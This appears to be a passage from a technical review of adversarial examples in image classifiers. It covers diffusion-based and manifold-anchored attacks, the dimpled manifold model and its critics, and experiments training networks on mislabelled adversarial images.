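Two of the other networks had been adversarially trained, and NatADiff fooled them 65% and 67% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that training against pixel attacks gives little protection against changes along a learned manifold.

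Part of NatADiff's success probably comes from the generated images themselves. The error rates in the first row are for real photographs, and Collins and colleagues give no comparable figures for Stable Diffusion images without an attack. Classifier guidance adds little more than a small perturbation, and small perturbations hardly affected the other networks, yet it still had a success rate of 30–44% against them. The networks may make many of those errors on Stable Diffusion's images even without an attack. The mixed prompt also makes the correct label uncertain, because "banana" is not clearly wrong for an image that shows a burger and a banana.

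Diffusion models can also give a better local linear approximation than the nearest photographs in a dataset, because they can generate neighbours as close as needed. *GeoEdit* (2026), an image-editing method, makes many small changes to a latent code, generates an image from each, and applies PCA to the results. The top components estimate the tangent space. However, the estimate describes the model's manifold, so any errors in that manifold carry over to it.

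Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, address the problem of unequal attack sizes. They keep the usual pixel limit and pull the perturbed image towards an approximate manifold before calculating the loss at each step. If z is the perturbed image, the ideal version of this operation chooses

u = argmin [ Ψ(u, z) + R(u) ] subject to ‖u − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where Ψ penalises differences from z and R penalises distance from the manifold. In tests on 12 networks, the method made 10 existing attacks more effective against networks other than the one they were designed to fool. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shared manifold. In their account, different networks learn similar class boundaries near natural images, while their boundaries away from the manifold differ.

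The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the method also learns a better starting perturbation and averages over several variants of the attacked network. The practical versions also only approximate the ideal operation. A latent diffusion model comes closest but requires a lot of computation. The versions that require less resize the image, filter its frequencies or reduce the number of brightness levels. These simpler operations suppress fine detail whether or not it belongs to natural images, so any improvement from them could come from smoother perturbations transferring better between networks rather than from the perturbations lying on the data manifold.

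## The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) set out to test a new account of how training shapes a classifier's decision boundary. They used an autoencoder only to find the tangent directions at each image and measured every perturbation in pixels, so the sizes of their on-manifold and off-manifold attacks are directly comparable. They revised the account in 2022.

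### Clinging and dimpling

In a simple example, the data manifold is a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube (k = 2, n = 3), and it contains training points from two classes. Shamir and colleagues argue that a trained network's decision boundary lies almost parallel to the sheet, passing just below the points of one class and just above those of the other, rather than forming the vertical walls through the sheet that one might expect.

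Shamir and colleagues describe this as happening in two phases. The boundary of an untrained network has a random position and orientation. Where it passes well above the sheet, the network gives all the points beneath it the same label. During training, the mislabelled points push the boundary down, while the correctly labelled ones don't move it. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, the mislabelled points pull it up. The boundary therefore moves towards the sheet from both sides in this first phase, which they call clinging. In the slower second phase, dimpling, the boundary develops shallow bumps that put each training point on the correct side. They compare the process to shaping a thin metal sheet with many small hammer blows.

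A simple formula shows the geometry. Let u be the position along the sheet and z the height above it, and suppose that the network labels points by the sign of

f(u, z) = h(u) + G · z

On the sheet, z = 0, so h alone determines the label. If G = 0, the boundary consists of vertical walls where h(u) = 0. Otherwise, it lies at height z = −h(u)/G. With h(u) = sin u and G = 10, the boundary is never more than 0.1 from the sheet. To change the label of the point at u = π/2, an attacker has to move it either 1.57 along the sheet or only 0.1 straight down. G has no effect on the labels of natural data, so this is a curved version of Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary.

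Shamir and colleagues use the model to explain several properties of adversarial examples. The perturbations are small because the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction. Robustness and accuracy conflict because a steep vertical gradient allows shallow dimples, which they consider easier to learn than deep ones. Adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images by deepening the dimples. (They also apply the model to networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images.)

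They explain in a similar way why a perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole looks like noise instead of something green and mushy. If the direction towards the nearest guacamole image is (1, 0, …, 0), a random perpendicular unit vector has the form (0, x₂, …, xₙ), with entries of around 1/√n, so it changes every pixel slightly. But almost any random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to a given direction, so this explanation does not require a dimpled boundary. An appendix to the same paper gives a more specific reason. Attacks limited in the L∞ norm rescale the change at each pixel to the same size, which makes the perturbation look like noise. L2 attacks don't do this, and their perturbations visibly follow the outline of the object.

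The argument that steep gradients make training easier is also incomplete. On a flat sheet, the term G · z is zero for every training point, so it cannot help the network fit the labels. A larger G makes the boundary's dimples shallower, but the network still has to learn the same function h. If the sheet is curved, the heights differ between training points, and the network can use them to tell the classes apart. The argument therefore holds only if the sheet is curved or the off-manifold gradients have another source, such as the unchanged starting weights in the later theorems of Melamed and colleagues.

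### Synthetic data

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in low dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units on points along a line in the plane, then on points in a flat sheet within a cube. In both cases, the boundary moved very close to the data within the first few passes through the training set, then gradually bent around the points. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) describes a similar experiment with a flat sheet in three dimensions, where the correct boundary was a sine curve. Training on perturbations normal to the sheet produced a boundary nearly perpendicular to it, but ordinary and adversarial training did not.

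In a larger experiment, Shamir and colleagues generated data with k = 128 and n = 3,072. They divided the latent codes into two classes with a flat boundary and mapped them to images in three ways: linearly, with trigonometric functions, and with polynomials. For each of 100 new images, they calculated one attack step δ and its projection Pδ onto the exact tangent space, and reported the average norm ratio

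R = ‖δ‖ / ‖Pδ‖

A ratio of 1 means the step lies entirely along the manifold. A random step here has a ratio of about √(n/k) = 4.9, the inverse square root of the random-direction baseline.

| Mapping | Norm ratio | Share of squared length on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.0001 | 99.98% |
| Trigonometric | 32.8 | 0.09% |
| Polynomial | 18.1 | 0.3% |
| Random step | 4.9 | 4.2% |

The two curved manifolds are the best evidence for the model, because their tangent spaces are exact and the share of the steps' squared length that lies on the manifold is 14 to 45 times smaller than chance predicts. The linear case shows that the effect is not universal. Shamir and colleagues explain that if a flat boundary can separate data in a flat subspace, the network gains nothing from leaving that subspace. The sheet in the cube was also flat, but its classes formed a chessboard pattern, which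 no flat boundary can separate.

To look for clinging in photographs, they trained a network to distinguish the even-numbered classes of CIFAR-10 (such as aeroplanes and frogs) from the odd-numbered ones (such as cars and cats). After each pass through the data, they measured the average distance from 100 images to the decision boundary. The distance fell during the early passes and then stayed roughly constant. This pattern fits the model, but we would expect it even if the boundary did not follow the manifold. An untrained network's output depends only weakly on the image, so a large change may be needed to alter the label. As the network learns to respond to images, smaller changes are enough.

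### Tangent spaces from an autoencoder

For photographs, Shamir and colleagues approximated the tangent space at each image in four steps:

1. Encode the image x as a code c with k numbers, and decode c to get the reconstruction x′.
2. Increase one entry of the code by a small amount, decode the result, and subtract x′. The difference is one tangent vector.
3. Repeat this for each of the k entries.
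4. Take the subspace spanned by the k differences as the tangent space, and use it at the original image x.

This is a compromise between PCA and a fully curved model. Each image has a flat subspace, as in PCA, but its orientation can change from one image to the next. The codes had 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on aeroplanes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks.

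Shamir and colleagues then measured three things. The first was the norm ratio for ordinary adversarial perturbations. The second was the on-manifold effect. An attack raises the score of the wrong class relative to the correct one, and the on-manifold effect is the fraction of this change that remains if one applies only the projected perturbation. The third was how far an attacker has to move an image when restricted to the tangent space, or to the directions perpendicular to it, as a percentage of the unrestricted distance.

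The on-manifold effect was 8% for MNIST, 4% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for ImageNet. On-manifold attacks had to move the images about four to six times as far as unrestricted ones, while off-manifold attacks needed almost no extra distance. Shamir and colleagues concluded that the networks' errors come mainly from off-manifold changes. They gave random values for the norm ratio but not for the other two measurements.

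### What a random subspace would give

The missing values follow from a short calculation. Suppose that the classifier is approximately linear near an image, and let g be the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The shortest adversarial perturbation is parallel to g. An attacker restricted to a subspace can use only the projection Pg, so the required distance grows by a factor of

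‖g‖ / ‖Pg‖ = R

For a random k-dimensional subspace, R is about √(n/k). The projected part of the unrestricted perturbation produces a fraction ‖Pg‖²/‖g‖² = 1/R² of the full perturbation's effect, or about k/n for a random subspace. An attacker restricted to the perpendicular directions must move 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times the unrestricted distance. The table lists the measurements, with the values for a random subspace in brackets.

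| Dataset | k and n | Norm ratio | On-manifold effect | On-manifold distance | Off-manifold distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 and 784 | 3.68 (7) | 8% (2%) | 364% (700%) | 103% (101%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 and 3,072 | 5.59 (4.89) | 4% (4%) | 623% (490%) | 101% (102%) |
| ImageNet | 3,584 and 150,528 | 5.5 (6.48) | 2% (2%) | 570% (648%) | 102% (101%) |

Most of the apparent preference for off-manifold directions is therefore what one would expect from any subspace with so few dimensions. On MNIST and ImageNet, attacks along the learned manifold were easier than attacks in a random subspace of the same dimension. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST resembles their linear synthetic data, because a linear classifier can separate the digits well, but this explanation does not apply to ImageNet.

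Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations favor off-manifold directions more than random ones do, and only slightly. About 3.2% of their squared length lies on the manifold, compared with 4.2% for random perturbations. The average on-manifold distance was 623% of the unrestricted distance, but the step size probably inflated this ratio. The attack stopped at the first step that changed the label. Unrestricted attacks used steps of 0.12 and needed an average distance of 0.30, while on-manifold attacks used steps of 1.2 and needed 1.87. If both overshot the boundary by half a step on average, the true distances were about 0.24 and 1.27, a ratio of 530%.

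The three measurements are also not independent evidence, because all the columns mostly reflect one quantity, the share of the gradient in the estimated tangent space. Given only the MNIST norm ratio of 3.68, the linear calculation predicts an on-manifold distance of 368%, an effect of 7.4% and an off-manifold distance of 104%. The measured values were 364%, 8% and 103%, and the agreement is nearly as good for the other datasets.

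### Theory of attacks in low-dimensional subspaces

The result for random subspaces was already known. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved it for classifiers with flat boundaries. If r is the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation and r_V the length of the shortest one within a random k-dimensional subspace V, then with high probability

√(ζ₁ · n/k) · r ≤ r_V ≤ √(ζ₂ · n/k) · r

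The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and on the accepted probability of failure, but not on n. In the paper's example, both are between 0.8 and 1.3 once k reaches 250. The distance within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions is therefore only about 10 times as large, and a change of that size may still be too small for people to notice.

Fawzi and colleagues extended the theorem to curved boundaries whose radius of curvature is at least 5ζ₂ · (n/k) · r. With k = 128 and r = 0.30, as in the CIFAR-10 test, this minimum is about 50. The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of √3,072, or about 55, so the theorem requires a boundary that is almost flat across the whole cube. Fawzi and colleagues nevertheless found the formula very accurate for several deep networks, and it also fits the measurements of Shamir and colleagues.

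Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the random subspace with an arbitrary one. They define the subspace's alignment at an image as the length of the projection of the unit gradient onto it, which is 1/R in the notation above. If the alignment is zero, small steps within the subspace bring the image no closer to the boundary. A random subspace has an alignment of at least √(k/n) − t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²n/2). For k = 128 and n = 3,072, the typical alignment is 0.20, and it exceeds 0.15 with at least 95% probability.

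The alignment can be much higher if the attacker chooses the subspace well. Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a method that in effect applies PCA to the gradients instead of the images. It collects the gradient directions at many images and keeps the top eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. If a few eigenvalues dominate, a small subspace is well aligned with the gradient at most images. They prove that the share of images on which an attacker can fool the network within a subspace depends on this alignment and on each image's margin, which is the ratio of the network's output to the length of its gradient at that image.

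Adversarial examples exist in many low-dimensional subspaces, including some with no connection to natural images. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack that fooled ImageNet classifiers over 98.6% of the time by changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. Attacks are difficult in very small subspaces, however. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, attacks in only a few dimensions often failed even when large perturbations were allowed. A stricter test of the dimpled manifold model is whether the alignment of the tangent space is well below √(k/n), as it should be if the boundary runs parallel to the data manifold. The alignment was that low on the curved synthetic manifolds, but not on the three image datasets.

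### The distance from the image to the learned manifold

One reason for the difference may be that the autoencoders were too inaccurate to find the real tangent spaces. Shamir and colleagues report the average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction, which can be compared directly with the length of an unrestricted attack:

| Dataset | Distance to the reconstruction | Unrestricted attack distance | Ratio |
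|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 1.01 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.88 | 0.30 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 38.8 | 0.149 | 260 |

The method calculates the tangent space at the reconstruction but applies it at the original photograph. On ImageNet, the distance between the two is 260 times the length of the attack, and on a curved manifold the tangent directions at two such distant points may be quite different. For CIFAR-10, the curved model, a 128-dimensional autoencoder, seems to fit worse than PCA. A typical photograph is about 4.4 from a subspace of only 98 principal components, by the earlier estimate, compared with 7.88 for the autoencoder, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1 in both cases.

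The paper also lists mean squared errors, but these do not match the L2 distances. If they are averages per pixel value, they imply distances of only 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even then, the reconstructions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would be further away than the adversarial examples.

A poor estimate of the tangent space could hide a real preference for off-manifold directions. If the estimated directions are nearly unrelated to the real ones, the norm ratio should be close to √(n/k) whatever the shape of the boundary. The image results are therefore weak evidence for or against the model. Shamir and colleagues suggest that their codes may have more dimensions than the true manifold, which would make the norm ratio too low. But extra dimensions also lower the ratio expected by chance, so correcting k would raise both the measured ratio and the chance value.

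The appearance of the on-manifold perturbations suggests that the tangent spaces captured some real structure in the data. To turn a 7 into a 9, the on-manifold attack drew a loop at the top of the digit, while the off-manifold attack added cloudy noise. On CIFAR-10, one perturbation turned an aeroplane into a ship, and its projection coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The decoder would not explain why the changes resemble the target class, although it makes almost any projected perturbation look smooth and structured. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to see.

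### Criticism and revision

In June 2021, soon after the first version of the paper appeared, Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine learning papers on YouTube, published a 74-minute video about it. According to the video's description, reproduced in Let's Play Index's *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Kilcher disagrees with the paper, proposes a rival "Stretchy Feature Model" and provides code for replicating experiments. One chapter of the video is about whether the paper has debunked Goodfellow's idea that adversarial perturbations point towards the centre of another class.

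The first version made three claims: natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, decision boundaries pass very close to it, and the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues treated the second claim as equivalent to the known fact that almost every image has an adversarial example nearby. The claim is stronger than that, because a boundary can come close to each image without following the manifold between them.

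In the revised version, Shamir and colleagues focus on the training process. They make clinging and dimpling their first main claim, illustrate it with the low-dimensional training runs, and put the norm ratios for photographs in an appendix. They also acknowledge that Tanay and Griffin, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and Stutz and colleagues had already linked adversarial examples to boundaries near the manifold or to directions off it. They list fewer explanations and drop, for example, the argument that all images of a class need perturbations of similar size because the boundary runs parallel to them.

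The revision adds the prediction that adversarial training should give the gradient a larger on-manifold component, because once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest path across the boundary is no longer perpendicular to the manifold.

### Later tests

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the same alignment without the problem of reconstruction error. They trained classifiers on images produced by an autoencoder, so that the data lay on the learned manifold. For one dataset of generated digits, with k = 10 and n = 1,024, they knew the manifold exactly. They were studying when gradients give meaningful explanations of a network's decisions, not testing the dimpled manifold model.

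On all six of their datasets, the gradient was more closely aligned with the tangent space than a random vector would be. On the generated digits, the average alignment was 0.31, compared with 0.10 by chance, which means that about 10% of the gradient's squared length was on the manifold instead of 1%. Most of the gradient was still off the manifold, but the on-manifold share was larger than chance, as in Shamir and colleagues' own MNIST results. For a sample of CIFAR-10 images with k = 144, the alignment was 0.27, compared with 0.22 by chance, so the small bias toward off-manifold directions that Shamir and colleagues found on that dataset did not reappear.

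The order of events during training also differed from the model. If the boundary first clings to the manifold, the gradient should become more perpendicular to the manifold early on. On the generated digits, Bordt and colleagues found that the gradient's alignment with the manifold started at the chance level, rose rapidly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. The later decline is compatible with a growing off-manifold gradient, but the early rise is the opposite of what the model predicts. The revised model's prediction about adversarial training fit the results better, since such training increased the alignment from 0.31 to 0.68.

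Shamir and colleagues also predict that adversarial training will produce sharper turns in the boundary, because the boundary has to form deeper dimples around the same points. In the formula z = −h(u)/G, halving G doubles both the depth of the dimples and their curvature, if h stays the same. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured both on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks had boundaries further from the images, as predicted, but the boundaries were flatter. This may be because adversarial training also makes h smoother, which the simple picture of deepening dimples leaves out.

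Paiton and colleagues also tested how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and most boundary points between these directions were also close to the image. If each of the nine wrong classes had one flat boundary nearby, the search should have found at most nine directions, because moving perpendicular to all nine gradients would not change any of the score differences. The linear calculation that works well for the tangent-space test therefore fails in directions perpendicular to the gradients. The sheet in a cube cannot show this because it has only one direction off the manifold, while a 128-dimensional manifold of CIFAR-10 images has 2,944.

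The regions beyond the boundary also seem smaller than the model implies. Shamir and colleagues describe vast half-spaces of "pseudo-images" above and below the manifold, which the network labels as cats or guacamole. If the boundary were nearly flat, an image just beyond it should keep its label under random noise about as often as one just before it. *Persistent Classification* (2024) tested this on ImageNet by finding the noise level at which only 70% of noisy copies keep the same label. For VGG16, a convolutional network, that level was about 13 times lower for adversarial images than for the originals. This may be partly because attacks stop soon after crossing the boundary. But on a straight path from a goldfinch to an adversarial example, noise tolerance dropped abruptly at the boundary, so the boundary there probably curves around the adversarial region.

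## Networks trained on mislabelled adversarial images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new networks on adversarial images labelled with the wrong classes. For example, a photograph of a cat, perturbed so that a network classified it as a deer, was labelled "deer". The new networks then classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes, although they look like noise to people. This is evidence against the off-manifold account, which implies that the perturbation added to the cat photograph has little to do with deer.

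### The experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the dataset's list, so that every cat becomes a deer, for example.
3. Perturb the image so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. The L2 limit is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.
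4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that relied on what people see would learn to label cats as deer, and its accuracy on the clean test set would be close to zero. But with perturbations from an ordinary network, the new network gave 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images their correct label and 16.2% the next label in the list. The expected result did occur when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, and the figures were then 5.8% and 65.5%.

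The result also counts against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come from overfitting. If the first network were sensitive only to quirks of individual training images, a second network could not use those quirks to classify new photographs.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image as harmfully as the limit allows:

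average of [ min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor features for being robust.

This suggests that removing non-robust features from the training data should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this by rebuilding each CIFAR-10 image from a different, randomly chosen one, changing its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85% accuracy on clean test images and 48% under L2 attacks of size 0.25. Training on the originals gave 95% and 4%, so the vulnerability depends partly on the training data.

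### A low-variance direction that predicts the label

PCA can discard a non-robust feature because it ranks directions by variance and ignores the labels. Suppose two equally common classes have means (3, 0.1) and (−3, −0.1). Within each class, the standard deviation is 3 along axis 1 and 0.05 along axis 2.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 18 | 0.0125 |
| Accuracy using this axis alone | 84% | 98% |
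| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| The same after an attack of length 0.2 | 0.66 | −0.89 |

The first principal component lies within one degree of axis 1 and explains more than 99.9% of the variance, but axis 2 predicts the label better. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 120x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. Moving the point (3, 0.1) to (3, −0.1) changes the label this classifier assigns. More than 99.9% of the perturbation's squared length is orthogonal to the first principal component, so a PCA-based test would classify it as off-manifold. However, a natural data point at (3, −0.1) is about 400 times as likely to come from the second class as from the first.

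To repeat the mislabelling experiment, we shift every point by 0.2 along axis 2 towards the other class and give it that class's label. The best classifier for the new data uses the sign of −x₁ + 120x₂. Its weight on x₁ has the wrong sign for the original data, but it still classifies 91% of the original points correctly.

The experiment fails if axis 2 contains no information. In the earlier tilted-boundary example, x₂ was zero for all the data and the classifier used the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. The attack moves (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2), and each point takes the other's label. The linear classifier with the widest margin on the relabelled points misclassifies both original points.

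The feature x₁ + 10x₂ counts as useful and non-robust under the definition above, even though it only mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Goh (2019) raised this kind of case in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that their definition allows it. They replied that if the perturbations had relied on such features, a network trained on the relabelled images would have failed on the clean test set, and theirs did not. The experiment is therefore a better test than the definition of whether a perturbation carries class information.

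Ilyas and colleagues analysed the general case with the Gaussian model that Xiao and colleagues later used. The best classifier gives component i a weight proportional to μᵢ/λᵢ, where μᵢ is the class mean along that component and λᵢ is the variance within a class. It therefore gives large weights to low-variance components if the classes differ along them at all. For a fixed total variance, an attack increases the loss least when the variance is equal in every direction.

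Such examples can overstate the effect for images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier of normally distributed data can reach perfect test accuracy even when an attacker has effectively mislabelled almost all of its training set. It reports that this does not hold for CIFAR-10.

### Leaked features and learning from errors

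*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version to robust features, which people can see. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen, using a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and an attack that can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling reduces the feature's correlation with the label to zero, and the attack raises it to 0.1, which a new network can learn from. If all cats are instead labelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", the correlation is −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would misclassify ordinary images. The version with fixed targets is therefore the better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

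Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network trained on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels also generalised to the original test set, so perturbations are not necessary. Wallace sees the adversarial experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as support for their view. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, its error reflects a real pattern in the data, and a second network can learn that pattern from the error.

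### The shifted manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain the result without features, using a version of the experiment with only cats and guacamole. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary passes a small distance ε below each cat image and ε above each guacamole image. The attack moves the cat images down by 2ε and the guacamole images up by 2ε, producing a warped copy of the manifold. The second network's boundary first follows this copy closely, then bends until it is ε below the raised images, now labelled "cat", and ε above the lowered ones, now labelled "guacamole". It is then ε above the original guacamole images and ε below the original cat images, in the same place as the first boundary.

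This works only if the second boundary stays close to the perturbed images. A flat boundary at the height of the original manifold would also separate the perturbed images, since every one labelled "cat" is now above it. But it would pass through the original images, so it could not separate those by class.

A more serious problem comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. The attack adds a second term to the usual loss:

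minimise J(f, x + δ, t) + average of J(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the correct class, and the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data. The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten still recognise the image. On CIFAR-10, both this attack and the ordinary one fooled f at least 98.6% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment, with the next class as the target:

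| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Second network gives correct label | Second network gives next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations cross the first network's boundary within the same size limit, yet the second network learned nothing useful from them. The direction of the crossing therefore matters too. Thousands of directions lead off the manifold of photographs, so the shifted-manifold explanation requires both networks to be sensitive to the same ones. Shamir and colleagues do not explain why perturbations transfer between networks, so they cannot yet say why the two networks would share these sensitivities.

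Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do and would remain after a network's "bugs" were fixed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's result fits a pattern in their own data. Among five architectures, the ones most often fooled by the first network's adversarial examples also learned most from the mislabelled images. The table does weaken another of their claims, that networks prefer the non-robust features to the visible ones, because with ordinary L∞ perturbations the second network followed the visible content more often.

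Nakkiran also built a dataset in which adversarial examples cannot come from useful non-robust features. The images are all black or all white (pixel values of −1 or 1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The first principal component, the direction from black to white, contains about 99.7% of the variance and all the information about the label. A robust classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction on almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after its first pass through the data, so Tanay and Griffin's explanation, overfitting, is correct in this case.

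### Why a second network can learn from perturbations

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that learning from perturbations works for a network with one hidden layer, provided that the training images are nearly perpendicular to each other and training continues indefinitely. Such a network ends up with a flat boundary given by

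F(z) = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · z)

where the λᵢ are positive weights. The most damaging perturbation of length ε follows the gradient of F, so it is proportional to Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, the weighted sum of one class's training images minus that of the other's. It may look like noise, but it is a blend of real images.

A second network trained on the perturbed images has a boundary with two terms. One comes from the unperturbed images with their new labels, and the other is a positive multiple of F. If the new labels are random, the first term largely cancels. For a test image weakly correlated with all N training images, the first term is then smaller than the second by a factor of about √N, so the second network agrees with the first network. The first term can dominate for images that closely resemble a few training images.

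The theorem's assumptions exclude ordinary datasets. For N images of equal length, it requires the cosine of the angle between any two to be below 1/(3N), or 0.000007 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In 3,072 dimensions, some pair among that many vectors must have a cosine of at least 0.017. Nearly perpendicular images of equal length also have nearly the same variance in every direction they span, so the theorem cannot explain why perturbations favour particular principal components, although it does explain how they can contain class information. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, proves for any data distribution that sufficiently wide two-layer networks make the same predictions whether they are trained on mislabelled adversarial images or on clean ones.

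### Features that share directions inside a network

A more recent explanation of adversarial vulnerability is based on the features inside a network. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs that represents some concept. A layer can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because natural images activate few features at a time, but an attacker can increase it by activating many at once.

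A simple example is a network with four classes and two internal dimensions. Each of its four inputs holds the evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network represents class 1 as "right", class 2 as "up", class 3 as "left" and class 4 as "down", so evidence for class 3 cancels evidence for class 1, and evidence for class 4 cancels evidence for class 2. Evidence of (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) becomes the internal point (0.5, 0.3), and the network correctly picks class 1. Suppose an attacker raises the second and third inputs by 0.06 and lowers the other two by the same amount. Class 1 still has the most evidence, 0.54 against 0.46 for class 2, but the internal point is now (0.38, 0.42), so the network picks class 2.

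Half of this perturbation's squared length is real evidence for class 2 over class 1, but too little to change the correct answer. The other half relies on interference from classes 3 and 4. A second network could learn from the real evidence, which would explain the result of the mislabelling experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a similar explanation but does not test it.

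Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and adversarial vulnerability are related. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break a layer's output down into a few active features. These autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an iterative attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so the evidence from that network is indirect.

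Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack for linear networks like the four-class example. The best perturbation is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s), where the matrix W maps inputs to the internal layer and w_s and w_t are the directions of the original and target classes. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features in the same way. The transfer rate rose from 5% with uncorrelated inputs to 98% with inputs whose correlations forced a single arrangement.

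The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of the other eight classes. Predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Interference between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on networks with enough dimensions for every class, which are also easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers may matter more. Stronger weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, reduced the narrow layer's effective dimension and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The increase shows that attacks exploited interference more, but not that the networks became easier to fool.

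### Whether the two accounts conflict

Shamir and colleagues call the two accounts complementary and equate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. Nakkiran instead describes the part of the gradient that contains class features as on-manifold and the rest as random and off-manifold. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to be off-manifold, because natural images do not activate the same combinations of features.

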